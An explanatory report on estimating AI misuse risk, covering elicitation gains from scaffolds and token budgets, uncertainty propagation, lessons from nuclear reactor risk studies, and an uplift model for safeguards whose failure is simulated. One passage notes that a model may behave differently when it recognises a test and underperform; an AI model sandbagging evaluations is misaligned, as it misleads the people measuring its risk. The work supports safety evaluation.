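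Uncertainty about the choice of tasks also matters more for a threshold than for a ranking. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* is an essay criticising the wide error bars of the research organisation METR. A reply posted under it points out that the error bars come largely from uncertainty in the task suite, so the differences between models are still generally significant. If the tasks are too hard, every model's score is too low by a similar amount. Comparing models removes most of this error, but comparing a score with a fixed threshold does not.

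### How much better elicitation adds

The factor of 1.5 was invented, but researchers have measured how much scores rise with better elicitation. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports one of the larger gains. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 per cent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software faults, with a simple scaffold, and 62.2 per cent with the best public scaffold known to use the same model. The better scaffold multiplied the odds of solving a task by 3.3. In the constructed example, the same factor would put the probability of being over the threshold at 99 per cent.

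In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran a more controlled comparison, giving five models the same general-assistant questions with three scaffolds. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 percentage points, but GPT-5.5's by only 6. The 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14. The simplest scaffold also had different tools, which may explain some of the gap. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but among the Anthropic models, the most capable one gained the most on the harder questions.

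Newer models also benefit more from extra computing. McFadyen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with token budgets far above the usual ones, and let the models submit answers repeatedly. Repeated submission raised scores on every benchmark where they studied it. In some runs the models received feedback on whether each answer was correct, as an attacker would see whether a break-in had worked. In its summary of this work, AISI reported that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25 per cent.

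AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million, which is enough to cross some capability thresholds. The odds of success rise eightfold. An average run with the larger budget cost around $10, which most attackers could afford. AISI warned that its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely and that other subjects might not show the same pattern.

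Other comparisons found little or no gain. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's general-purpose scaffolds with two commercial ones that companies had optimised for their own models. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold for Opus 4.5 in 50.7 per cent of the samples, and Codex beat METR's scaffold for GPT-5 in 14.5 per cent. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tried three scaffolds with two models on 50 coding tasks and found differences of at most 8 percentage points, most of them statistically indistinguishable from zero.

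These results can be reconciled because going from a weak set-up to a good one can more than triple the odds of success, while switching between good set-ups often changes little. A developer's elicitation factor therefore depends on how well it has already tested the model. For a model that starts with a 30 per cent success rate, a gain of 8 percentage points multiplies the odds by 1.4, so a factor of 1.5 is plausible for a careful developer but probably too low for a careless one.

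No test can show that elicitation is complete. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) aims for the score that a motivated attacker could probably reach, but says there is always some way to improve a model's performance and no clear point at which to stop. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. If it underperforms, the elicitation gap is one-sided, because its true ability can only be higher than its score.

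### From a score to a yearly risk

Even a perfect estimate of the success rate would not show how much harm to expect. For that, the constructed example needs the simple risk formula with an elicitation factor, *e*, added:

*R* = *N* × *u* × *e* × (1 − *m*)

*N* is now the number of attempted attacks per year, *u* is how much the model raises each attempt's probability of success, as estimated from the developer's tests, and 1 − *m* is the share of the model's help that gets past the safeguards. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) models risk similarly, by multiplying how often an attack begins, how likely it is to succeed and how much harm it does.

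Suppose the developer's limit is 0.001 extra successful attacks per year, or one every 1,000 years. Each input has a lognormal distribution, so its logarithm follows a normal distribution. This suits estimates that might be off by a factor of two or ten in either direction.

| Input | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Log-variance | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 3.3 | 10 | 30 | 0.446 | 13% |
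| Added probability of success | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1.960 | 55% |
| Elicitation factor | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.178 | 5% |
| Share escaping safeguards | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.957 | 27% |

Multiplying the medians gives 10 × 0.001 × 1.5 × 0.05 = 0.00075, which is below the limit. A developer who used the best single guess for each input would conclude that the model was safe enough.

The full distribution is easy to find, because taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition. On a bell curve, the 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the middle. An input that might be out by a factor of *f* in either direction therefore has a log-variance of (ln *f* / 1.645)². If the inputs are independent, their log-variances add up, here to 3.541. The standard deviation of ln *R* is the square root of that, 1.882, and the other summaries follow:

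Mean = 0.00075 × exp(3.541 / 2) = 0.0044

95th percentile = 0.00075 × exp(1.645 × 1.882) = 0.017

Exceedance probability = 1 − Φ(ln(0.001 / 0.00075) / 1.882) = 1 − Φ(0.153) = 44 per cent

Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. A Monte Carlo simulation would give the same answers within sampling error.

The model passes on its median risk, but its mean risk is more than four times the limit and its 95th percentile is about 17 times the limit. There is also a 44 per cent chance that its risk is over the limit, which the single figure of 0.00075 does not show. Regulators in other industries have had to choose between means and percentiles for the same reason.

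The mean of 0.0044 is well above the typical outcome, since the analyst believes there is an 83 per cent chance that the true risk is lower. About 59 per cent of the mean comes from the worst 5 per cent of cases, where evidence is thinnest and the assumed shape of the curve matters most, so a developer could reasonably object that it mostly reflects a guess about extreme cases. But the median avoids this problem only by ignoring how bad those cases are, even though they are the reason for having a limit.

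Some engineers use a conservative bound instead of distributions. If every input is set to its 95th percentile, the risk is 30 × 0.01 × 3 × 0.25 = 0.225, or 225 times the limit. There is only about a 1 in 800 chance that the true risk is higher, because all four inputs are unlikely to be so bad at once. The bound is simple and hard to criticize as optimistic, but it would prohibit many acceptable models.

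The lognormal curves have two flaws, though neither changes the mean by more than about 2 per cent here. About one draw in 900 makes the share escaping the safeguards larger than 100 per cent, which is impossible. Beta distributions, which some risk models fit to experts' answers, avoid this. The curve for the elicitation factor also gives a 17 per cent chance to values below 1, which a one-sided gap should rule out.

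### Correlated inputs

The calculation treated the four inputs as unrelated, although attackers who get more help from a model are probably also better at evading its safeguards. Suppose the logarithms of the added probability of success and the share escaping safeguards have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the sum then gains an extra term:

2 × 0.5 × √1.960 × √0.957 = 1.370

The total log-variance rises from 3.541 to 4.911. The median stays at 0.00075, but the mean roughly doubles from 0.0044 to 0.0087 and the 95th percentile rises from 0.017 to 0.029. The exceedance probability rises only from 44 to 45 per cent.

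The chance of exceeding 0.001 stays almost the same because that limit is close to the median. Widening a distribution moves probability towards both ends but moves very little across a point near the middle. If the limit were 0.01, well out in the tail, the same correlation would raise the chance of exceeding it from 8 to 12 per cent. An analyst who reported only the chance of exceeding 0.001 would conclude that the correlation didn't matter, even though it had doubled the expected number of attacks.

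Correlation is also hard to measure, and nobody has the data to calculate the 0.5. Jackson and colleagues discuss Bayesian networks, which explicitly represent how one event depends on another, as when a late stage of a cyberattack is possible only if an earlier one succeeded. But specialists then have to estimate many conditional probabilities, and Jackson and colleagues note that it is difficult to get well-calibrated estimates from them. An easier precaution is to run the calculation with several plausible correlations and see whether the decision changes.

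### Where more testing would help most

The added probability of success accounts for 55 per cent of the variance in ln *R*, and the elicitation factor for only 5 per cent. Elicitation had a large effect in the threshold test, where it raised the probability of being over the line from 11 to 49 per cent. Its share of the variance is small because the risk calculation already includes the best guess of 1.5, and only the uncertainty about that guess adds variance. The uncertainty about how far success on test tasks translates into success in real attacks is much larger, and the threshold test does not include it.

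Murray and colleagues list this as one use of a risk model because it identifies the largest sources of uncertainty, and therefore the most valuable evaluations. The table below shows what would happen if further research narrowed one input at a time without changing its median.

| Change | Mean | 95th percentile | Chance of exceeding 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0044 | 0.017 | 44% |
| Added probability of success known to within a factor of 3 | 0.0021 | 0.0078 | 42% |
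| Share escaping safeguards known to within a factor of 2 | 0.0030 | 0.012 | 43% |
| Elicitation factor known exactly | 0.0040 | 0.015 | 44% |

Knowing the elicitation factor exactly would lower the mean by less than a tenth, while a better estimate of the added probability of success would more than halve it. On these figures, the developer should fund trials that compare people with and without the model before funding more elicitation. Such trials are slow and may not reduce the uncertainty much. For example, the laboratory trial with 153 novices could not establish whether AI had helped or hindered them on the core tasks.

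This ranking depends on the invented ranges. The measured gains from better scaffolds and larger budgets suggest that a factor of two either way is too narrow for a developer that has done little elicitation. With a factor of five, elicitation would account for 22 per cent of the variance, the same share as the safeguards. The ranking also covers only variance, not the cost of testing, so a cheap test of a minor input may be worth more than an expensive test of a major one.

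The exceedance probability falls by only a few percentage points in any row, again because the limit is so close to the median. To reduce it to 5 per cent with the median still at 0.00075, a developer would have to know the total risk to within a factor of about 1.33, which is hardly achievable with inputs like these. In practice, the developer would need better safeguards or evidence that the risk was lower than previously estimated.

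A trial might also find that the model adds more to an attacker's chances than the developer had assumed, which would raise both the median and the mean. The mean after the trial, averaged over all the results the developer thinks possible, is still 0.0044, because studying a model does not make it safer.

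## Nuclear reactor risk studies and how they carry uncertainty through

Nuclear engineers have done calculations like these since the 1970s, using thousands of accident sequences instead of one short formula. In this practice, called probabilistic risk assessment, they break an accident into separate events, give each a probability and combine the probabilities. The practice took about 15 years to reach its modern form, and AI researchers who want to report risk as a distribution have borrowed much of it.

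### Risk as a set of scenarios

A common starting point is the definition by Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. A risk analysis, they wrote, answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answers for one scenario form a triplet, and the risk is the complete set of triplets:

*R* = {(*s*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ)}

Here *s* is a scenario, *p* is its probability and *x* is the damage it would do.

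Kaplan and Garrick considered the familiar formula "probability times consequence" misleading. By that formula, an accident that kills one person every year carries the same risk as one that kills 1,000 people every 1,000 years, though a government might prepare for the two very differently. They preferred a risk curve, which shows the probability of at least one death, at least ten deaths, and so on.

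Even a curve leaves out how sure the analyst is. An analyst might estimate that a certain pipe breaks once in 10,000 years but be far from certain about that rate. Kaplan and Garrick wrote that a single number is "not a big enough concept" for risk, and they drew a family of curves, each for a different level of confidence. The analyst is 90 per cent confident that the true frequency of each level of damage is no higher than the 90 per cent curve shows. Kaplan and Garrick also added a category for scenarios nobody had listed, although Garrick later named incompleteness as the main criticism of the method.

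They were just as doubtful about fixed limits. In their view, whether a risk is acceptable depends on its benefits and on the alternatives. A small risk is unacceptable if people could get the same benefit more safely, and a larger one may be worth taking. This objection applies to risk thresholds as well as capability thresholds, and estimating the probability more accurately does not resolve it.

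### Fault trees, event trees and common causes

Engineers estimate the probabilities with two kinds of diagram. A fault tree traces a failure back to its causes, and an event tree traces a mishap forward to its possible outcomes. The example below uses invented numbers and simplifies an illustration in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975).

Suppose a large pipe breaks in a reactor's cooling system. The emergency systems need electricity, and this fault tree shows how they could lose it:

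- No power for the emergency systems, if either of these fails:
  - Control circuits: probability 0.00001
  - Main supply, which fails only if both of these fail:
    - The outside grid: 0.1
    - The backup generators, which fail only if both of these fail:
      - Generator A: 0.01
      - Generator B: 0.01

The analyst multiplies the probabilities of causes that must all occur together. If any one cause is enough, adding the probabilities is a close approximation when they are small. Both generators fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so the main supply fails with probability 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.00001. Adding the 0.00001 probability that the control circuits fail gives a 0.00002 chance of having no power.

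That figure then goes into the event tree. Suppose the pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the emergency cooling fails one time in 1,000 even with power, and the systems that contain radioactivity fail one time in 100. Power, cooling and containment can each work or fail, which gives eight combinations. Only four matter, because cooling and containment both need power, and containment makes little difference if the core stays cool. The last two columns give the expected number of each outcome per billion years of operation.

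| Power | Emergency cooling | Containment systems | Outcome | Generators fail independently | Generators share some causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Not needed | No core melt | 999,000 | 999,000 |
| Works | Fails | Work | Core melt, small release | 990 | 990 |
| Works | Fails | Fail | Core melt, large release | 10 | 10 |
| Fails | Fails | Fail | Core melt, large release | 20 | 118 |

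For the final column, suppose that one generator failure in ten has a cause that also disables the other generator, such as contaminated fuel or a mechanic who makes the same mistake on both. The chance of losing both is then 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.009² = 0.00108, almost 11 times the earlier figure. Core melts become only about 10 per cent more frequent, but large releases rise from 30 to 128 per billion years, because a loss of power also disables the systems that would have contained the radioactivity. A third generator of the same type would hardly help if the shared causes disabled it too.

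In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned cables that served several safety systems at once, an example of what engineers call a common-cause failure. Analysts look for common causes by asking which parts share a room, a manufacturer, a power supply or a maintenance crew.

### The Reactor Safety Study

Before the 1970s, American regulators relied on what the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* calls the three Ds: design basis accidents, deterministic design and defence in depth. Engineers chose a set of severe accidents, designed the plant conservatively to survive them, and added several layers of protection in case one failed. An official 1957 study estimated an upper limit on the damage from a large accident but gave little attention to its probability.

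In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a study of that probability. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the project in 1975 and published the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400, that October. The study took about 60 people three years and cost about four million dollars. The team modelled two plants in detail, one of each main American type. It wanted a realistic estimate instead of a deliberately pessimistic one.

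No American commercial reactor had suffered a core melt, so the team had to estimate the probability of one from the failure rates of parts. A few hundred reactor-years of operation were not enough to estimate most of those rates. The team therefore borrowed records for similar parts from coal and oil power stations and chemical plants, then raised the rates and widened their ranges for parts that would face steam and radiation in an accident. The top of a range was usually 10 or 100 times the bottom. The team gave each rate a lognormal distribution and used Monte Carlo simulation to combine them into a distribution for the failure probability of each system.

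When parts share the same uncertain failure rate, such a simulation should draw one value for all of them. Suppose both generators in the example are the same model, and the analyst knows their failure probability only to within a factor of three either side of 0.01. Drawing a separate value for each generator gives a mean probability of 0.00016 that both fail. But if the true rate is high for one, it is high for the other, and using one value for both raises the mean to 0.00024, even when neither failure causes the other. The same problem arises in AI risk models when two steps depend on one uncertain test result.

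The study estimated that a core would melt once in 20,000 reactor-years. It gave the uncertainty in its accident probabilities as a factor of five either way, which for a core melt means between once in 100,000 and once in 4,000 reactor-years. Most melts would kill nobody outside the plant. With 100 reactors running, the chance of an accident that killed 1,000 people or more was one in a million per year, about the same as the chance given in the summary for a meteorite killing that many.

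### The Lewis review

The study's summary troubled some members of Congress, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the whole study. The group included past critics and defenders of the work. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound and recommended using it more widely. They could not tell whether the estimated probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the error bounds were, in general, "greatly understated". They concluded that the factor of five was too small but could not say what it should have been.

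Their most striking example concerned control rods, which shut a reactor down. The study needed the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail, and it knew that a single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods fail independently, the answer is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻¹². If one failure in 100 affects all three, the answer is 10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶. The study treated these as lower and upper bounds and took their geometric mean:

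√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

An ordinary average of the same bounds is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times higher, and nothing in the data favoured either kind of average. The reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind". The bounds differed by a factor of a million, but the rest of the calculation used only 10⁻⁹, so the final error range left out the uncertainty about the control rods. When data were this thin, Lewis and colleagues would have preferred to state bounds and carry them through the later stages, provided that the bounds were not too wide to be useful.

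The reviewers also found that the study left out errors in some of the ways a containment building could fail and in the biological effects of radiation. It applied results from two plants to 98 others without adding any uncertainty for the differences between them. It often reported medians, which some readers mistook for means, so they thought the predicted failure rates were lower than they were. But the reviewers did not think the widespread use of lognormal curves mattered much, because a different curve would seldom have changed a fitted value by more than a factor of two or three.

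People who disagreed about the size of the risk could still agree that the error range was too narrow. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, written by Science Applications, Inc., a contractor that had worked on the original study, concluded that the study's mean was probably 12 times too high but that its error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13. Lewis said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television programme *Nuclear Reactors* that he thought Rasmussen agreed that the uncertainty was understated.

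Human behaviour was harder to estimate. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, has objected that plant risk studies assume far fewer mistakes by workers than operating experience shows. Lewis and colleagues thought the study gave workers too little credit for improvising during an accident, as they had at Browns Ferry. These errors would bias the risk estimate in opposite directions, but nobody could show that they cancelled out.

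The NRC accepted the review in January 1979. In a statement its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable. It also supported more use of probabilistic risk assessment. Staff could use the method to compare accident sequences or designs, but they could not use the study's probabilities as the principal basis for any regulatory decision.

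Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, after a valve stuck open and operators misread the situation. The study had listed small losses of coolant and human error among the important contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was not giving them enough priority. By then, America's largest reactors had run for somewhat more than 300 reactor-years. For 300 reactor-years, the study's central estimate implied a 1.5 per cent chance of a melt, and the top of its range implied about 7 per cent. One accident is weak evidence about a rate, but it fits a wider range better than the one the study gave. But the containment building held and very little radioactivity escaped, which also supported the study's claim that most melts would do little harm outside the plant.

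### Expert panels and published ranges

The official investigations of Three Mile Island recommended more use of probabilistic methods, and one of them called for numerical safety goals. The main technical result was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Severe Accident Risks* (NUREG-1150), published in final form in December 1990. It analysed five plants separately, including the two studied in 1975. The Commission substantially changed the analysis after criticism of a 1987 draft, and two more groups then reviewed a second version.

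The biggest change was in how analysts handled questions that neither data nor computer models could answer, such as how much pressure a containment building could withstand. In 1975, the analysts had often supplied such judgements themselves. For NUREG-1150, the NRC set up six panels of 6 to 11 specialists from national laboratories, reactor companies, consultancies, universities and its own staff. In this procedure, known as expert elicitation, the organisers defined each question precisely and trained the experts to express beliefs as probabilities. The experts studied the evidence and discussed it together, then each separately gave a probability distribution and the reasons for it. The organisers generally averaged the distributions with equal weights, so disagreement made the combined distribution wider.

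The analysts then sampled all the uncertain inputs together using Latin hypercube sampling, a form of Monte Carlo simulation that divides each input's distribution into equally probable slices and draws one value from each. This covers the whole distribution with far fewer runs than random draws would need, so about 200 runs per plant were enough. Each run carried one set of values through the whole calculation, from the first equipment failure to the deaths and cancers outside the plant. Uncertainty early in the calculation, like that about the control rods, could therefore widen the range of final results.

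The published results were ranges. For accidents that began inside the Surry plant in Virginia, the mean was 40 cases of core damage per million reactor-years, with a 5th percentile of about 7 and a 95th percentile of 130. That is a factor of about four either way, which is no wider than the range Lewis and colleagues had rejected, but it covered one plant instead of 100 and rested on better evidence.

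Estimates of earthquake risk were much more uncertain. Expert judgements from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory about how often strong earthquakes occur gave Surry a median of 15 cases of core damage per million reactor-years and a mean of about 120. Judgements from the Electric Power Research Institute, the industry's research body, gave a mean of 25. A formal procedure had made the disagreement visible but provided no way to determine which group was right.

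### How the American regulator uses the results

In 1986 the NRC adopted numerical safety goals. For someone living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed a thousandth of the risk from all other accidents, or about 1 in 2 million per year. A similar goal for cancer deaths sets the limit at about 1 in 500,000 per year. Because these risks are hard to calculate, the NRC also uses a simpler guideline of no more than one case of core damage in 10,000 reactor-years.

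The NRC compares the mean with its goals and guidelines. Earthquakes alone put Surry's mean above the guideline of 100 per million reactor-years under the Livermore judgements, although its median was far below. Under the industry's judgements, even the mean was below the guideline. Whether Surry met the guideline could therefore depend on whether the mean or the median was used, and on which experts' judgements were used.

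So the regulator compares a single number with a threshold, much as AI developers do, but that number is the mean of a distribution that analysts have to work out first. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in 1998 for owners who want to change something at a licensed plant, treats this as the normal procedure. Owners may skip the full calculation only if they show that shared uncertainty of the kind in the generator example is unimportant.

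Under the guide, the NRC will normally not consider a change that raises the mean frequency of core damage by more than 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. It may accept an increase of between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 if the plant's total frequency is below 1 in 10,000. The nearer a result is to a limit, the more closely staff examine the uncertainty.

Even when the calculated risk is acceptable, a change to a plant must comply with existing rules, preserve defence in depth and keep sufficient safety margins, and the owner must monitor its effects. An owner therefore cannot remove a backup system just because the calculated risk is acceptable without it. These requirements protect people when the calculation is wrong, including when it omits something.

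### Six levels of treating uncertainty

In 1996, Paté-Cornell published a six-level scale of ways to treat uncertainty, and the history of reactor safety includes examples of most of the levels.

| Level | What the analyst provides | Reactor example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A hazard, with no estimate of its size | A core could melt |
| 1 | The worst case, with no probability | The 1957 upper limit on damage |
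| 2 | A plausible upper bound | The accidents that a plant must survive by design |
| 3 | A best estimate | One core melt in 20,000 reactor-years |
| 4 | A risk curve | The 1975 curves for numbers of deaths |
| 5 | A family of risk curves | The curves that Kaplan and Garrick proposed |

A higher level takes more work and is not always worth it. If even the worst case is tolerable, level 1 is enough. A plausible upper bound can also justify a cheap precaution. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it decided to protect Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model had crossed the threshold. Bounds are less useful for comparing risks, because one analyst's bound may be far more pessimistic than another's. Level 5 is worth the effort when the decision is expensive and more research could change it.

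Many assessments use no numbers. Paté-Cornell (2025) notes in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that qualitative assessments generally describe risk with adjectives such as "small". Such an adjective can apply at any of the six levels, so readers cannot tell whether "small" refers to a worst case or a best guess.

### What carries over to AI

Scenario analysis transfers easily to AI. An attack that uses an AI model also has stages that can succeed or fail, and models of AI-enabled cyberattacks already use this structure. Expert elicitation and the search for common causes of failure also transfer. Two filters trained on the same examples may miss the same disguised request, just as two generators may fail because of the same bad fuel.

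Getting the numbers for an AI system is a bigger problem. Engineers can list a reactor's pumps and valves, find failure records for them, and combine the rates according to how the parts connect. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that nobody can divide a neural network into parts like this. Its behaviour also changes with new training, and it may fail in ways its designers never considered. They compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. Jackson and colleagues add that language models can fail in ways that hide the error, whereas classical methods assume analysts can mostly specify failures in advance.

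AI developers can test a filter against thousands of harmful requests and count how many get through, which is more direct evidence than the 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* had for many reactor parts. But those counts apply only to the requests in the test. The *Reactor Safety Study* left out sabotage, while misuse of AI is deliberate by definition. Unlike a failing pump, an attacker who learns that one safeguard is weak will use that route more often, so the probability of an attack and the probability that it succeeds are not independent.

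Evidence about AI also goes out of date faster than evidence about reactors. The 1975 study took three years, and its two plants were still running when NUREG-1150 analysed them again 15 years later. Anthropic's longer biological studies were out of date as soon as they finished.

Because data are lacking, Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors for less precise estimates. Their framework starts with a list of a system's aspects, grouped into capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances (what the system has the means to do) and the parts of society it could affect. Assessors trace paths forwards from a capability to a harm, and backwards from a harm to the capabilities that would make it possible. They then rate each path's likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

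Jackson and colleagues call the approach robust and defensible, though Wisakanto is one of them. The approach does follow the Lewis review's advice to state bounds when data are thin. If an assessor can say only that a probability is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, reporting it as 1 in 3,000 adds no information.

However, bands widen quickly when analysts combine them. Suppose the yearly probability of an attack is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and an attack would kill between 100 and 1,000 people. The expected number of deaths per year is then between 0.01 and 1, a factor of 100. If the limit were 0.1, the bands could not show whether the risk exceeded it. Without a distribution inside each band, analysts also could not calculate a mean to compare with the limit or the probability of exceeding it. Bands can separate very large risks from very small ones, but the difficult release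 decisions will probably concern models whose risk is near the limit.

The reactor industry's other protections are also hard to copy. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probabilities with deterministic requirements, which a system must meet however unlikely the accident is. An engineer can show from physics and tests that a vessel will withstand a given pressure. Developers cannot yet give such guarantees about a model's behaviour, so Touzet and colleagues call for research into AI systems whose safety people can prove. Until then, developers can use several layers of safeguards, but they have to estimate from tests how well each safeguard works and how often the safeguards fail together.

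## An example safety case for safeguards against misuse

Once a model can help someone cause serious harm, its developer can no longer rely on an inability argument and has to argue instead that safeguards keep the risk low. Companies pay testers to probe those safeguards, but the time testers need to get past them, say, 40 hours, doesn't show how much harm the safeguards would prevent.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to calculate risk from the performance of safeguards. In its example, a hypothetical developer offers an AI assistant through its own service and wants to show that, with safeguards, the assistant adds no more than a fixed amount to the expected harm per year. The paper does not specify the type of attack. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary by one of the organisations behind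 the paper, calls the calculation the critical link between the performance of safeguards and overall risk.

### The uplift model

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation an uplift model. It treats safeguards as a cost in time, because people who want to cause harm will give up eventually, and time spent getting past safeguards is time they can't spend on the attack. The model has seven inputs:

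- *a* is the expected number of attempts per year. An attempt means that a novice, someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.
- *f*(*t*) is the distribution of the time *t* that people invest in an attempt.
- *D* is the expected damage per successful attempt, in deaths or money.
- *p*₀(*t*) is the probability that an attempt succeeds, given time *t*, if nobody has the assistant.
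- *p*₁(*t*) is the same probability if people have the assistant without its safeguards.
- *Q* is the number of harmful requests a novice would make per month without safeguards.
- *E*(*r*) is the total extra time that the safeguards add to *r* requests.

Experts on the threat estimate *a*, *f*, *D* and *p*₀. They use the results of dangerous-capability tests to estimate *p*₁ and *Q*. Only *E* comes from testing the safeguards.

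If *p*₂(*t*) is the probability of success with the safeguards in place, the yearly risks and the uplift *U* are:

Risk with no assistant: *R*₀ = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*₀(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Risk with the safeguarded assistant: *R*₂ = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*₂(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Uplift: *U* = *R*₂ − *R*₀

Effect of the safeguards: *p*₂(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₁(*r*/*Q*)

Each integral is the average probability of success across everyone who makes an attempt. In the last equation, safeguards only delay success. Someone who would have reached a given probability of success after *r* requests still reaches it, but *E*(*r*) later.

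The paper's equation for *R*₀ contains *p*₁ where it should have *p*₀. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the paper defines *p*₀ as the probability with no assistant and then never uses it. If someone used the formula as printed, *U* would compare the safeguarded assistant with an unsafeguarded one. Since safeguards only add time, *U* could never be above zero, and every assistant would pass.

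### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose novices make 10 attempts a year and each success does $100 million of damage. Without an assistant, the probability of success is 0.01 per cent after one month and grows with the square of the time invested. With an assistant that has no safeguards, novices work three times as fast. They would make 60 requests a month, and safeguards add half a day to each, which adds a month to every month of useful work.

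| Time invested | Share of attempts | Success with no assistant | Success with safeguarded assistant | Success with unsafeguarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.09% |
| 4 months | 25% | 0.16% | 0.36% | 1.44% |
| 12 months | 5% | 1.44% | 3.24% | 12.96% |
| Average | | 0.119% | 0.268% | 1.071% |

Multiplying the averages by 10 attempts and $100 million gives an expected harm of $1.2 million a year with no assistant, $2.7 million with a safeguarded assistant and $10.7 million with an unsafeguarded one. The uplift is $1.5 million with safeguards and $9.5 million without them. In this example, the safeguards remove 84 per cent of the added risk even though they only double the time an attempt takes. About 60 per cent of the remaining harm comes from the 5 per cent of people who persist for a year. With the misprinted formula, the uplift would be minus $8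 million.

If the safeguards quadrupled the time instead of doubling it, the equation for *p*₂ would give an uplift of minus $0.5 million, as if the assistant prevented attacks. This happens because the equation holds people's requests fixed, however long they take. In reality, people would stop using the assistant, so a developer should count any negative uplift as zero.

The delay also varies from person to person. Clymer and colleagues define *E*(*r*) as a random variable but put it into the equation as if it were a single number. Suppose the safeguards triple the time for half the novices and don't slow the other half. The average is still a doubling, but the uplift rises from $1.5 million to $4.8 million, because the people who lose no time are much more likely to succeed. The developer therefore has to calculate the risk for each kind of person and average those risks rather than the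 delays.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model and say that some are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative. One is that the assistant affects risk only by changing the time an attempt needs, so the equations use the same *a*, *f* and *D* with and without the assistant. They leave out the additional uplift from people who make an attempt only because the assistant makes success look possible, and from people who persist longer because they are making progress.

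### When the safeguards suddenly fail

Safeguards that work at release may stop working later, when many more people use the assistant. The imaginary developer's policy is therefore to release the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the limit, keep testing the safeguards after release, and correct a dangerous deployment within one month, restricting access if necessary.

To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate the worst case. Their program spreads the starting dates of attempts at random over several years, then makes the safeguards useless from a chosen day. People partway through an attempt keep their progress. The program places them at the point on the unsafeguarded curve with the same probability of success, and they continue along that curve. It calculates the expected harm for each day, converts it to a yearly rate, and averages the results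 of many runs.

In the paper's example, the risk rises after the failure and crosses the limit three months later, so Clymer and colleagues conclude that a one-month response is fast enough. They describe the month as an arbitrary placeholder for a developer's conservative estimate of its response time, including the time to notice the problem.

The worked example behaves in much the same way. Suppose the limit on uplift is $5 million a year and the safeguards fail completely.

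| Months since failure | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift ($ million a year) | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 5.9 | 9.5 |

The uplift passes $5 million after 3.2 months. It takes that long because a year-long attempt that ends a month after the failure has had only one month of unrestricted help. If the developer restores the safeguards after a month, the uplift stops rising at $2.7 million but then takes about a year to fall back to $1.5 million, because people keep the progress they made in that month.

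This argument only works for slow attacks. If someone could cause large-scale harm within days of the failure, a developer that took a month to respond would be too late. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open question.

### What the simulation keeps fixed

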